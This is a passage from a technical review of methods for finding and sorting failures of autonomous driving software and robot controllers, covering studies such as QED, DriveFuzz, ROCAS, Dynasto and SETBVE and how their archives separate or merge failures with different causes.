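Including repaired copies of the system under test in the panel would be more useful. If engineers retrained one copy on gaps and another on walls, and both repairs worked, the first would do best on the wide gap and the second on the high wall, so the two courses would no longer look alike. This turns the repair test into an index, much as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* sorted crashes by running the crashing inputs on successive versions of a program. This method works only for faults that engineers already know how to repair, so it is better suited to sorting failures after a search than to guiding one.

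### Measures that need only one agent

Teoh and colleagues also criticise the ranking for needing many trained agents, and propose a measure of novelty that needs only one. Their method, CENIE, fits a probability distribution to the situations an agent has met on earlier courses and what it did in them. It then runs the agent on a new course, and rates the course as more novel if the agent's situations and actions there are less likely under that distribution.

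CENIE is used to choose training courses, but the calculation would also work with a fixed agent. It resembles the curiosity score in CureFuzz and has the same limitation for an archive. A single novelty number can show that a fall is unlike earlier falls, but not which falls belong together.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, indexed simulated battles and wrestling matches by what they looked like. They passed video frames from each run through an image-recognition model and compared the resulting 2,560 numbers. An ordinary grid with that many axes would need far too many cells, so their archive moves its cell boundaries as new behaviour appears. A video would probably distinguish a fall into a gap from a collision with a wall, even if every walker failed at both, but it would be less help in distinguishing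 two mechanisms that produce the same visible fall.

### Swarm controllers indexed by environment

In *QED*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) wanted swarms of small wheeled robots to recover when some of the robots broke down. They planned to evolve a large archive of controllers in advance, then search it for one that still worked after the breakdown. Each controller is a neural network, and all ten robots in a swarm use the same one.

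Quality-Environment-Diversity (QED) indexes a controller by the environment in which it was tested. Six settings describe the environment: the robots' top speed, the number of robots, the size of the arena, the number of obstacles, and the ranges of two kinds of sensor. Each setting has four possible values, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. The search is MAP-Elites, except that it tests each mutated controller in a randomly drawn environment, and that environment determines the controller's cell.

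Bossens and Tarapore compared this with three archives indexed by behaviour, also with 4,096 cells each:

- *Hand-coded.* Three numbers record how evenly the robots visited the arena, how far they stayed from its centre and how many places they visited.
- *SDBC.* Ten numbers summarise the run by averages and standard deviations of quantities such as speed and the distance to the nearest robot.
- *SPIRIT.* For each of 64 combinations of sensor readings, the descriptor records how often the robots chose each of 16 actions, which makes 1,024 numbers.

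The swarms had five tasks: gathering together, spreading out, moving as a flock, patrolling the arena and patrolling its border.

### Full cells without extra variety

| Index | Cells filled in its own archive | Cells filled in a common archive |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (QED) | 4,094 | 49 ± 20 |
| Hand-coded behaviour | 1,091 | 55 ± 10 |
| SDBC | 130 | 26 ± 2 |
| SPIRIT | 127 | 51 ± 11 |

QED's nearly perfect coverage is evidence of almost nothing about its controllers. The search tested about 2.4 million controllers in random environments, or roughly 590 per cell, so the cells would have filled up whatever the controllers did.

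For a fairer comparison, Bossens and Tarapore ran the controllers from all four archives in the normal environment and sorted them again by SPIRIT's behaviour measure. QED then lost its lead, filling about as many cells as the hand-coded and SPIRIT archives. The typical distance between behaviours was also nearly the same for all four. Thousands of different environments did not produce as many different behaviours, just as the generated kitchens had different layouts but the same division of work.

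### Recovery from injected faults

To test recovery, the researchers drew one of eight conditions at random for each of the ten robots. Seven were faults and the eighth was no fault:

- The front proximity sensors always gave their lowest reading, always gave their highest, or gave random readings.
- The left wheel, the right wheel or both wheels turned at half speed.
- The sensor that locates neighbouring robots had a large error.

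They sampled 250 such combinations and applied each to all five tasks. For each damaged swarm, they searched the archive for the controller that now performed best. They assumed the swarm could test controllers without limit, although a real swarm could try only a few.

The faults typically reduced performance by 23–25%, and switching to the best controller in each of the four archives cut the loss to between 8% (QED) and 12% (SPIRIT).

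These percentages compare each archive with its own performance before the faults, which favours archives that started out weaker. On the spreading-out task, QED's best controllers reached 81–87% of the highest recorded performance, compared with 93–100% for the other archives. For example, a swarm that falls by 8% from 84% ends up at 77%, while one that falls by 12% from 97% still reaches 85%. QED beat the other archives on performance after recovery in 9 of 15 comparisons, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. It did best on the two patrolling tasks and badly on spreading out. With every archive, the flock recovered to only 17–24% of the highest recorded performance.

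The hand-coded archive did comparatively badly on the patrolling tasks. One of its axes counted the places the robots visited, which is close to what the patrolling score rewards. Bossens and Tarapore suspect that this overlap limited the variety of good controllers, and cautiously advise against axes that resemble the score. A similar overlap may have helped with the lane-keeping car, but the aim there was to find many failures rather than a choice of alternatives.

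The researchers found no direct relation between the type of fault and how much performance the swarm lost. An archive that sorted damaged swarms by lost performance would therefore have mixed sensor faults with wheel faults.

### What an average can miss

Bossens and Tarapore give two reasons why an environment might describe a controller better than statistics about its behaviour. Averages over a whole run can hide brief interactions between robots. It may also be easier to say where a controller does well, such as in a crowded arena, than to describe how it moves.

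Suppose two controllers patrol equally fast and keep the same average distance between robots. One turns a robot away as soon as another approaches, while the other waits until they almost touch. In the normal arena, ten robots share 16 square metres and rarely meet, so the averages hardly differ. An archive indexed by these averages puts both controllers in one cell and keeps whichever patrols slightly better. In QED's most crowded environment, 20 robots share 4 square metres, eight times the normal density. Late turns cause a traffic jam there, so the controller that turns early performs better and is kept in the cell for that environment.

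The border-patrolling task gave a similar result. Robots with one slow wheel drove in circles, and they blocked the rest of the swarm when it used controllers from the behaviour archives. With a controller from QED, the other robots stayed close to the walls and avoided the circling ones. That controller had evolved among a larger number of faster robots, where avoiding collisions mattered more. Performance fell by 2% with QED, compared with 7–8% with the other archives.

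This success does not show that environments make better axes, because QED changed both the axes and the conditions in which controllers evolved. Its controllers evolved in many environments, while those in the behaviour archives evolved only in the normal one. Some of QED's environments also resembled the faults. In a quarter of them, for example, every robot had half its normal top speed, much like a robot whose wheels both turn at half speed. Bossens and Tarapore did not include a behaviour archive evolved in the same environments, which would have shown how much the index itself contributed.

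A tester can change the environment to tell failures apart even when the agent is fixed and no rival controllers compete for a crowded arena. The invented car crossed the outer edge of its lane both when it reached its steering limit and when fog hid the markings. Rerunning each failure in clear air would separate them, because the car would stay in its lane on the gentle bend but still drift wide on the sharpest one. This takes one extra run per failure for each setting the tester changes and doesn't require repairing the software.

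## Driving failures whose causes were identified

Few studies of driving software trace failures back to their causes. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) found that debugging these systems has received far less attention than testing them. Tracing causes is hard partly because each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single drive, and its output changes what the sensors pick up next. The studies that did trace causes kept no archive, but their results show where the failures would have fallen in an archive indexed by scenario settings or by observed behaviour.

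### From failed drives to 34 bugs

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presented DriveFuzz, which searches for scenarios that make driving software fail. It starts with a route in the CARLA simulator, then adds vehicles, pedestrians or slippery puddles and changes the weather. If a drive ends without a failure, DriveFuzz scores how badly the car drove, counting hard braking, hard turns, skids and close approaches to other road users. It then builds on the worst drive. DriveFuzz therefore uses outcomes to guide its search, but it combines them into a single score instead of arranging them in a grid.

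The team tested Autoware, a complete driving system, and Behavior Agent, a simpler one supplied with CARLA. Automatic checks looked for collisions, speeding, lane invasions, other traffic violations and cars that stood still for more than 60 seconds. To find the cause of a failure, the researchers replayed the recorded messages between the software's modules and asked four questions:

- Did the sensors read the surroundings accurately?
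- Did the perception module interpret the readings correctly?
- Did the planner find a feasible path?
- Did the controller issue suitable commands?

They attributed the failures to 34 bugs, one of them already known. Of the 33 new ones, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in the simulator.

Developers had confirmed ten of the bugs, but the researchers did not repair them and rerun the failures, so the repair test might give a different count. For example, Autoware could not attach the right tags to traffic lights, stop signs or speed signs. The list includes these as three bugs, but one correction might fix them all.

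### Twenty-five bugs with the same label

The bug table lists every symptom that each bug produced across all runs. Counting its entries gives the following totals.

| Symptoms of the bug | Number of new bugs |
|---|---|
| Collision only | 10 |
| Collision and lane invasion | 8 |
| Collision with other combinations of symptoms | 7 |
| No collision | 8 |

Kim and colleagues report that the collision check contributed to finding 76% of the bugs, which matches 25 of the 33 new bugs (75.8%). Including the known bug gives 74% (25 of 34) if it did not cause collisions, or 76% (26 of 34) if it did.

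Whichever denominator is right, the collision label covers many different causes. If pairs are counted as they were for the invented car, one collision from each of the 25 bugs would add 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs with the same label and different causes. Autoware alone has 15 bugs that can end in a collision. Its 17 bugs produce only five kinds of symptom, so an archive that filed failures by symptom and kept one for each could hold examples of at most five bugs.

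The label also separates failures that share a cause, since 17 of the 33 bugs produced more than one symptom. Behavior Agent, for instance, cannot plan a new path after missing a point on its route, and attempts impossible manoeuvres to get back to that point. This bug led to a collision in some scenarios and a lane invasion in others, depending on the car's position and what was nearby.

### What the settings add

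For 11 bugs that other road users or objects can trigger, the researchers varied the object's colour, shape, position and movement, as well as the weather. Neither weather nor colour affected any of the bugs. An archive with an axis for fog could therefore store a copy of each bug at every fog level.

One of these bugs made Autoware hit a stationary vehicle that partly blocked a junction, but only if the vehicle stood between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting point, a 66-centimetre range. If an archive's cells were 5 metres wide along this axis, only about 13% of random positions in the cell containing that range would expose the bug (0.66/5), so one or two safe results would be poor evidence that the cell is safe.

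Indexing by settings can also group failures that have different causes. One bug in Autoware misplaces the car on its map while it turns. Another makes the car cut across the kerb on sharp right turns, because the controller steers towards a point too far ahead. Both can occur on the same bend, so an archive indexed by road shape, like those made for the lane-keeping car, could put them in one cell.

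A scenario setting and a failure label are sometimes not enough to tell two bugs apart. Behavior Agent has two bugs that appear when a puddle covers part of a bend, and both can cause collisions or lane invasions. The first is that the agent cannot plan a new path. The second is that its controller keeps adding power while the wheels slip, so the car surges forward when it reaches dry road. Fixing the first requires changes to the planner, while fixing the second requires some form of stability control. A grid of puddle position and failure label could easily keep only one of these bugs. Recording how much power the controller requested while the wheels were slipping would probably separate them.

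### More failures from the same three bugs

The driving-quality score helped DriveFuzz find more failures. In six-hour tests of Autoware, repeated three times, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. But those 19 failures came from only three bugs, one of which the starting scenario had already exposed. Kim and colleagues do not say how many bugs DriveFuzz found without the score, so it is unclear whether the score also helps find more bugs.

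### Changing the scenario while keeping the cause

Cao and colleagues began with known failures and tried to generate more with the same cause. In 1,000 DriveFuzz runs on Autoware, 169 failed at least one check. Many failed several, and the records contain 150 red-light violations, 76 lane invasions, 23 collisions and 10 cases of immobility. Collisions occurred in only 14% of these failures, whereas 15 of the 17 Autoware bugs in the earlier table could cause one. The two testing campaigns differed, but how often a label appears may not indicate how many causes it covers. The labels also contained errors. A manual audit found 13 failures whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's records and marked another 19 as uncertain.

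From the 169 failures the researchers selected 30, deliberately including more of the rare kinds. Their tool, Bug2Scenario, then works as follows.

1. A language model reads the scenario, the trace and the label, then writes down the suspected mechanism and the conditions that variants must keep.
2. The model proposes variants with different road users, routes, puddles or weather.
3. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario file and reject impossible ones, such as a vehicle placed off the road.
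4. The simulator runs the variant with the same driving software.
5. Reviewers compare the new run with the original failure.

The reviewers gave each variant one of three grades. *Strictly preserved* means the symptom and the trace or video clearly support the same mechanism. *Partial or boundary* means some of the defining evidence remains but the reviewers could not confirm the whole mechanism, for example because a similar conflict produced a weaker symptom. Everything else counts as *not preserved*.

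For comparison, the same language models wrote variants from only a summary of the original scenario and its failure label. In one of the original failures, the car had collided with another road user in its path. The label-only variant produced a red-light violation, while the variant based on the suspected mechanism reproduced the collision. The label "collision" evidently did not specify which parts of the scenario to keep. This example does not show two collisions with different causes, because the label-only variant produced no collision.

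### How often the mechanism survived

Six language models each wrote one variant of every failure by each method, which gave 180 variants per method.

| Result | Suspected mechanism supplied | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly preserved | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Partial or boundary | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |
| Strict and boundary cases together | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

Strict preservation rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.104). With boundary cases included, the increase was 10.6 points and statistically significant (p = 0.011). Both tests treat the 180 pairs of variants as independent, although they come from only 30 failures. If some failures are easier to reproduce with one of the methods, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

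The gain also varied by label. For failures that included a red-light violation, strict preservation rose from about 30% to 40%. For failures that included a collision, it fell from 11 to 8 of 72 variants, so the collision example above is not typical of the strict results.

The successful variants are good evidence that indexing an archive by scenario settings separates failures that share a cause. The 65 strict variants came from 21 of the original failures, about three for each. If the archive's axes were the weather, the route and the position of other road users, failures from a single mechanism could fill several cells. The number of cells would depend on their width and on how far each variant moved from its original, which the researchers do not report.

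Some variants failed without clearly preserving the original mechanism, which shows the weakness of labels. When the suspected mechanism was supplied, 94 variants failed at least one check, and reviewers confirmed the original mechanism in 65 of them. When only the label was supplied, 87 failed and reviewers confirmed the mechanism in 53. Some of the remaining failures may have had the right cause but too little evidence to confirm it. An automatic first sort classified 10 variants in the first group and 15 in the second as different failures. Most of the other unsuccessful variants produced no failure or an incomplete recording, so they don't show whether labels separate causes.

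All these results depend on human judgement. Two doctoral students took part in the review, but the study does not report how often they agreed or whether they knew which method had produced a variant. A reviewer who has read about the suspected mechanism may also be more likely to see it in the video, and nobody repaired the software to check whether that mechanism caused the failure.

Failures with more labels were harder to reproduce. With the mechanism supplied, the strict success rate was 62.5% for failures with one label, 25.0% for two and 5.6% for three. Several faults may have combined in the drives with several labels, but their records were also less reliable. One drive was labelled as a collision, a lane invasion and immobility, but its execution record confirmed only the collision. The researchers made 132 further attempts on the nine failures that had no strict variant, feeding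 earlier results back to the language model, and three attempts succeeded.

### Repeating an accident with one thing changed

A controlled rerun can test a suspected cause more directly. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) first changed the surroundings and then the software's configuration to see which changes prevented an accident.

1. Replay the accident in the simulator.
2. Leave the software alone and search for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident.
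3. Compare the messages between the modules in the accident and in the accident-free run, and find the module whose messages diverged first.
4. Restore the original surroundings and search that module's configuration for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

The car must drive almost as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, a car that never set off would count as a successful repair. Step 3 is there to save time, because the driving system Apollo has 1,114 configuration parameters and a search through all of them found no answer within 12 hours.

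Feng and colleagues applied the method to 144 simulated accidents from earlier studies, including the DriveFuzz study. They sorted the accidents into 12 types and, for ten types, found a configuration parameter that prevented the accident. Four types from Apollo involved a collision at an intersection.

| What happened | Parameter that prevented it | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
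| The software took a slow car for a stationary object | speed below which an object counts as still | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The car turned left into an oncoming truck that it was trying to overtake | minimum overtaking distance | 10 | 40 |
| The car wavered between overtaking and yielding until it was too late to stop | time buffer for overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| The car hit a truck sliding on wet ground | sideways safety buffer | 0.1 | 1.0 |

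These types cover 78 of the 144 accidents. An archive indexed by traffic situation and label would have put all 78 in the cell for collisions at intersections and kept only one. The descriptions in the first column differ between types, so observed behaviour can be informative about causes. But people wrote those descriptions after the accidents and could mention whatever seemed important in each one, whereas an archive has to measure the same few quantities in every run.

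A shared parameter doesn't guarantee a shared cause either. The driving system LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout because it mistook a red truck for a red light, and on another road because it read the wrong traffic light. Raising the same braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 prevented the first failure, and raising it to 0.9 prevented the second. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent both, but the car might then also ignore real red lights. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original accidents, and the car completed more of its missions than before. That test might not reveal whether the car still stops when it should. As with the repair test, a change has to be narrow to provide much evidence about the cause.

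### The truck that slid sideways

In the accident with the sliding truck, the car drove straight across an intersection on a rainy day while the truck turned left in front of it. The car did not give way, and it hit the truck. Each stage of the investigation produced a different explanation for the collision.

Turning the truck from 310° to 300° moved it out of the car's path and prevented the collision, so the truck's angle helped to trigger the failure.

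Changing the configuration also prevented the collision. The messages pointed to the planning module, where increasing the sideways safety buffer from 0.1 to 1.0 made the car treat a wider area as blocked.

The buffer is only an extra precaution, and the planner should have detected that the truck was in the way even without it. The planner represents the truck as a box and checks whether the box overlaps the car's path. Reading the code showed that the planner took the box's angle from the truck's direction of travel, not from the way the truck was facing. The two normally agree, but the truck was sliding at an angle on the wet road, so the box did not overlap the car's path even though the truck was blocking it.

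The car hit the truck at 10 km/h with the original code. After the researchers repaired the code to use the truck's actual angle, the car stopped and waited.

A rough calculation shows why the larger buffer also worked. If the truck is 10 metres long and the box's angle is wrong by 10°, each end of the box is about 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres from its true position. If the buffer is measured in metres, the extra 0.9 metres just about covers this error. But the box would still be wrong, and in other scenarios the wider buffer could make the car stop for vehicles that are safely out of its way.

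### Triggers and defects

A *trigger* is a condition in the scenario whose removal prevents the failure without any change to the software. A *defect* is the part of the software that a repair would change to stop the original scenario from failing. The table lists the sliding truck and three bugs found with DriveFuzz.

| Failure | Trigger | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo hits a sliding truck | the truck faces away from its direction of travel | the code takes the truck's angle from its path |
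| Autoware stops for good at the foot of a steep hill | the road flattens abruptly | the software accepts the road ahead as an obstacle |
| Autoware clips a vehicle while turning | the vehicle stands in the 66-centimetre window | the software treats its own car as a point without width |
| Behavior Agent hits an object while turning or changing lanes | the object is in a lane the car is about to enter | the planner checks only the lane the car is already in |

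A setting axis can identify a trigger. If the tester had included the slope of the road or the position of the stationary vehicle as an axis, those failures would fall in recognisable cells. However, these settings do not identify the defect, and one defect can have many triggers. Behavior Agent's planner, for example, can miss an object at a junction, at a roundabout or during a lane change. A grid of road types would split these failures across three cells, although one repair should eliminate them all.

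A tester could use the module that diverges first as an outcome axis, since it is closer to the defect. For Apollo, this would separate the collision in which it mistook a car for a stationary object, which points to the prediction module, from the three other collisions at intersections, which all point to planning. Using this axis would take a lot of computation, because finding the module requires an accident-free version of each failure, and each attempt to produce one takes another simulation.

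Some failures have a clear trigger, but researchers disagree about whether the software is defective. In one type of accident, another vehicle struck the car from the side or from behind. Moving that vehicle prevented the accident, but no configuration change did. Feng and colleagues regard such collisions as generally unavoidable and outside what driving software should handle. But Kim and colleagues count the lack of any response as a missing feature, since the sensors had detected the approaching vehicle. The number of causes a tester counts therefore depends on what the tester thinks the software should do.

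### Crashes with several triggers

Changing one factor at a time can give confusing results when several factors interact. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, studied simulated cars steered by neural networks on tracks with 10 to 14 obstacles. In one crash, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 changed the outcome. Yet with only obstacles 7, 8 and 9 on the track, the car crashed in the same way.

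Obstacles 0 and 5 therefore mattered in the original scene but were not needed for the crash. Removing either one while the others were in place presumably changed the car's course enough to avoid the collision. Once all the unnecessary obstacles were gone, the car was again on a course that led to the collision. The researchers call a set like 7, 8 and 9 a *sufficient explanation* because it reproduces the failure on its own and no smaller set within it does. A single crash can have several such explanations.

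With 14 obstacles, checking every possible set takes up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 simulations, so the researchers rank the obstacles first. An older measure of responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the smallest number of obstacles, including the one being scored, that must be removed together to change the outcome. It gives all five obstacles a score of 1, so it cannot rank them. The new measure also lets obstacles move and accounts for the distance. An obstacle's responsibility is then 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the smallest change that involves it and alters the outcome. The last column below gives *d*, calculated from the published scores.

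| Obstacle | Responsibility | Size of the change, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The three obstacles in the explanation now come first. These scores are estimates from 200 random changes to the scene, so a larger sample might find smaller changes and raise some of the scores. Yaacov and colleagues also ran broader tests on 15 tracks with five different numbers of obstacles. The new ranking placed the obstacles from explanations earlier than the old ranking did in 74 of 75 comparisons, and the two were about equal in the other.

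The method could help a tester decide which settings to use as axes of the archive. If tiny shifts of one obstacle repeatedly change the result, its position is worth recording precisely, while an obstacle with little influence can be left out. But the analysis changes only the track and treats the neural network as a black box, so it finds what triggers a crash but not the defect in the network. A network that steers too late might cause crashes with entirely different explanations, and crashes involving the same three obstacles might need different repairs.

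## Combining settings and behaviour in one search

Scenario settings can identify what triggers a failure, and observed behaviour is often closer to the defect, so testers have good reason to use both. Zohdinasab and colleagues built grids for the lane-keeping car with one axis for a setting and one for a behaviour. A tester can also use the two in separate steps, for example by searching over settings and then sorting the failures by behaviour.

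### Learning to provoke a crash, then varying the start

*Dynasto* divides the work in this way. The systems under test are two controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They drive on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, with one other car on the road. The search has two steps:

1. *Learn how to provoke a crash.* A reinforcement learning program drives the other car. At each moment it can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. The starting conditions hardly vary in this step, which takes 3,000 of the 4,000 evaluations.
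2. *Vary the start.* A genetic algorithm picks one of the recorded crashes and changes both cars' positions, lanes, target lanes, headings and speeds. The other car repeats its recorded actions, while the car under test reacts afresh.

In step 1, the other car's actions depend on what the car under test does, so nobody knows them before the run. In step 2, they become scenario settings because they are a fixed list that the tester can read in advance.

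The program in step 1 earns a large bonus for a collision, but only if the other car left enough room when it cut in or braked. Otherwise it could learn to swerve in front of the car at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. For a leading car at speed *v*₁ and a following car at speed *v*₂, in metres per second, the required gap in metres is

(*v*₂² − *v*₁²)/10 + 0.2*v*₂ + 5.

The first term is the difference between the two braking distances, the second is the distance the follower covers during a 0.2-second reaction time, and the third is a fixed margin of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the gap must be 10 metres. If the follower travels at 29 and the leader at 20, the gap must be 44.1 + 5.8 + 5 = 54.9 metres.

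This rule already sorts crashes coarsely by cause, because it discards those that were the other driver's fault. It may discard too many, since one condition, as written, rejects a crash if the other car accelerated while behind the car under test at any point in the run, even if the acceleration had nothing to do with the collision.

### How the crashes become groups

*Dynasto* checks for duplicates by settings during the search and by behaviour afterwards, when it groups the failures. The settings check rejects a start that differs from an earlier one by less than about 1.5% of each parameter's range on average.

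1. Describe each valid crash by 24 numbers, which record the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps. Remove crashes whose numbers are nearly the same as another's.
2. Translate each remaining run into a list of event codes, one per time step. For example, 6 means that the other car cut in ahead, 7 that it braked ahead in the same lane, 0 that nothing notable happened and 999 that the cars collided.
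3. Count the edits needed to turn one list into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one code.
4. Link each run to the runs most similar to it. A link has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the number of edits.
5. Divide the resulting network into groups that have strong links inside and weak links between them, using a standard method called the Leiden algorithm.

Step 1 can delete a failure with a different cause. A run lasts up to 40 time steps, so two crashes may end the same way after different mistakes, and the last eight steps would not show the difference.

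The edit count in step 3 also treats timing and events alike. The first list below is the team's own example, and the other two are invented.

| What happened | Event codes | Edits from the first run | Link weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other car cuts in, then brakes | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 0 | – |
| The same events, three steps later | 0 0 0 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 3 | 0.25 |
| The other car is already ahead and brakes | 0 0 0 0 0 0 7 7 999 | 1 | 0.50 |

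The run without a cut-in counts as more similar to the first run than the run with exactly the same events does, though an engineer would probably group them the other way round. The codes can also be ambiguous, because the method adds them when two events coincide. If the car under test changes lanes into a car alongside (code 1) just as that car brakes slightly ahead of it (code 7), the sum is 8, which is also the code for braking in a different lane.

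These flaws may matter little in practice, since the team tuned the grouping to match about 100 scenarios it had already sorted into seven groups. But this also means the groups partly reflect what people considered similar.

### What varying the start added

Each driving system had roughly 200 failures in 12 groups, or about 17 failures per group on average. Training the other driver and varying the start at the same time produced about 22% more groups than only training the other driver. Doing one after the other, as *Dynasto* does, produced about 20% more again. The combined gain is about 46% (1.22 × 1.20 = 1.46), close to the team's figure of 50% more than the trained driver alone. The lead over other methods reached 70%.

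This is better evidence of variety than a count of cells along the axes that guided a search, because the genetic algorithm varied how each run started, while the groups depend on what happened afterwards. Some of the increase may still come from the larger number of failures. Each run links to a fixed number of neighbours, so a bigger collection can split into more groups even if it contains nothing new.

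Varying the starts mattered more than choosing them with a genetic algorithm. Random starts produced only slightly fewer groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The genetic algorithm found 31% more failures on one of the two systems, but most of the extra failures seem to be further examples of the same patterns.

### Whether a group has one cause

The team watched videos from representative groups and saw the car under test do the following:

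- change lanes into a vehicle alongside,
- merge so close in front of the other car that it was hit from behind,
- copy the other car's lane change and collide with it,
- fail to brake when the car ahead slowed down.

In another pattern, which appeared in only one of the systems, the car moved within its lane to avoid the other car, then changed lanes into it.

The inspection established that these crashes were valid and that the car had behaved unsafely, but not why. Most of the patterns involve a lane change without enough room. Training had rewarded both controllers for keeping to the right-hand lane, so a single learned habit of moving right regardless of traffic could explain several groups. Failing to brake, by contrast, might have two causes, such as the reward for high speed and a lack of training examples in which the car ahead braked hard.

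Each controller trained for only 8,000 steps, so it would be practical to test repairs here by retraining on one group's crashes and then rerunning the others.

Grouping failures is at least safer than storing them in archive cells, because a group keeps all its members. A failure with an unusual cause stays in the collection even if it is put in the wrong group. But the Leiden algorithm assigns every failure to a group, so the unusual failure may be grouped with many ordinary ones, and an engineer who watches one video per group would miss it.

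### Input and output axes in one archive

Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2025), in *SETBVE*, put both kinds of information in one archive. They tested ordinary functions rather than agents and looked for boundaries, which are pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs. Each pair's score is the distance between its outputs divided by the distance between its inputs. Suppose a function reports whether a number is positive or negative. The inputs −1 and 1 are 2 apart and the two output texts are 0.73 apart, so the pair scores 0.73/2 ≈ 0.37.

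The archive has four axes, two of each kind:

- the total length of the inputs in characters (setting),
- how much the lengths of the inputs vary (setting),
- how many of the two inputs cause an error (outcome),
- which two categories the outputs belong to or, for functions without categories, how much the outputs differ in length (outcome).

One function checks whether a point lies inside a circle of radius 80. The coordinates of the points (−79, −9) and (−80, −10) total 11 characters, counting minus signs, and are similar in length. Neither point causes an error, and one is inside the circle while the other is outside. These four facts determine the pair's cell.

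Akbarova and colleagues compared SETBVE with AutoBVA, an earlier tool that searches only for high scores. They measured coverage as a share of the cells in which any method had found a high-scoring pair, because some cells can never be filled. For example, the combined length of two inputs is always at least two characters. The table shows results for four of the ten functions after ten minutes.

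| Function | AutoBVA | SETBVE, random draws only | SETBVE, random draws and mutated elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size as text | 57.9% | 91.1% | 99.95% |
| Point in a circle | 35.7% | 72.3% | 58.0% |
| Body mass index | 3.4% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Calendar date | 5.5% | 79.7% | 73.8% |

SETBVE led in coverage by 37 to 82 percentage points across all ten functions. AutoBVA's pairs scored higher. On calendar dates, they averaged 96% of the best known score for their cell, compared with 27% or less for SETBVE's.

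SETBVE's lead over AutoBVA in coverage is partly due to the measure, which counts cells that SETBVE defines and AutoBVA was not designed to fill. The lead also doesn't show that combining input and output axes helped. Testing that would have required running one archive with only the input axes and another with only the output axes.

More surprisingly, the elites contributed little. Mutating them clearly helped on one of the four functions and reduced coverage on two. The random draws did so well because the sampling method produced numbers of all lengths. Plain random 64-bit integers covered at most about 10% of the cells, because about 99% of them have 18 or 19 digits and so nearly all fall at one end of the input-length axis. The better method in effect sampled along the setting axes directly, as a tester could with the spacing of the bottles.

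### Splitting and merging among boundaries

Several of the pairs that SETBVE found and AutoBVA missed come from the function that turns a number of bytes into text. One pair is −1 and −2, which the function reports as "-1B" and "-2B". Another is two neighbouring negative numbers with 14 digits. If a negative file size should be an error, both pairs show the same fault, and one added check would fix it. The archive still separates them because input length is one of its setting axes, and the pairs lie at 4 and 30 on that axis.

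For the calendar function, the same archive can put different boundaries in one cell. SETBVE found the step from a valid to an invalid day at the end of January but missed the one at the end of March. Both months have 31 days and a one-digit month number. For years with the same number of digits, the two boundaries have the same input lengths, number of errors and difference in output length. They therefore fall in the same cell, where one can displace the other, which may explain why SETBVE missed the March boundary. AutoBVA, which has no cells, found it.

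Adding outcome axes to setting axes therefore doesn't prevent either error. The setting axes can still split a fault that the outcome axes would have kept together, and all four axes can leave out the detail that matters, in this case the month.

For testers of agents, the most useful part is the search for pairs of scenarios. Engineers learn more from a failing scenario paired with a similar safe one than from the failure alone, because the small difference between them points to the trigger. The number of failures in a pair would also make a simple outcome axis, with only three values (zero, one or two).

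### Counting variety by inputs alone

A search can use both settings and behaviour but still favour one when measuring variety. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, Peltomäki and Porres (2024) train a neural network to produce many different tests that violate a single requirement. They use behaviour only to decide whether a test fails, and measure variety among the failing tests by their inputs alone. To calculate this score, which they call *IF-diversity*, they group failing tests with similar inputs and divide the number of groups by the number of failing tests.

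By this measure, their generated tests were typically as varied as random ones, but came much closer to failure or failed outright. Peltomäki and Porres argue that failures under varied conditions help engineers find the root cause. That is plausible, since an engineer who sees a car fail on the same bend in three kinds of weather can rule out the weather. But three such failures are evidence about one cause, even though they count as varied in the score.

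Suppose two of the invented car's tests count as similar if they differ by at most one level in curvature and one in fog. The failures at curvature 4 with fog 1 and with fog 3 then form two groups and score 2/2 = 1, although both come from the steering limit. The failures at curvature 4 with fog 3 and at curvature 3 with fog 4 form one group and score 1/2, although they have different causes.

### Parameter distance as a sign of new failure modes

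Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, go further and treat varied starting conditions as a sign of new failure modes. Their method, PtoP, also has two stages, but it chooses the starting conditions before the behaviour. It places 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car under test, and a separate program then steers them during the run.

PtoP chooses the start in two steps. A *spreading step* generates random candidates and picks the one farthest from any start already used. A *refining step* then moves up to five of the road users towards positions that a learned model predicts to be dangerous, while pushing them apart. The model learns from collisions and near misses in earlier runs, so PtoP uses past behaviour to help choose new settings.

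To measure variety, the researchers listed the starting positions and orientations of all road users in each failing scenario and averaged the distances between these lists. They called this average *parameter distance*. They then tested PtoP without the spreading step on the driving system Apollo, in four maps of the CARLA simulator.

| Map | Runs with a violation, full PtoP | Without the spreading step | Parameter distance, full PtoP | Without the spreading step |
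|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1% | 20.2% | 0.331 | 0.301 |
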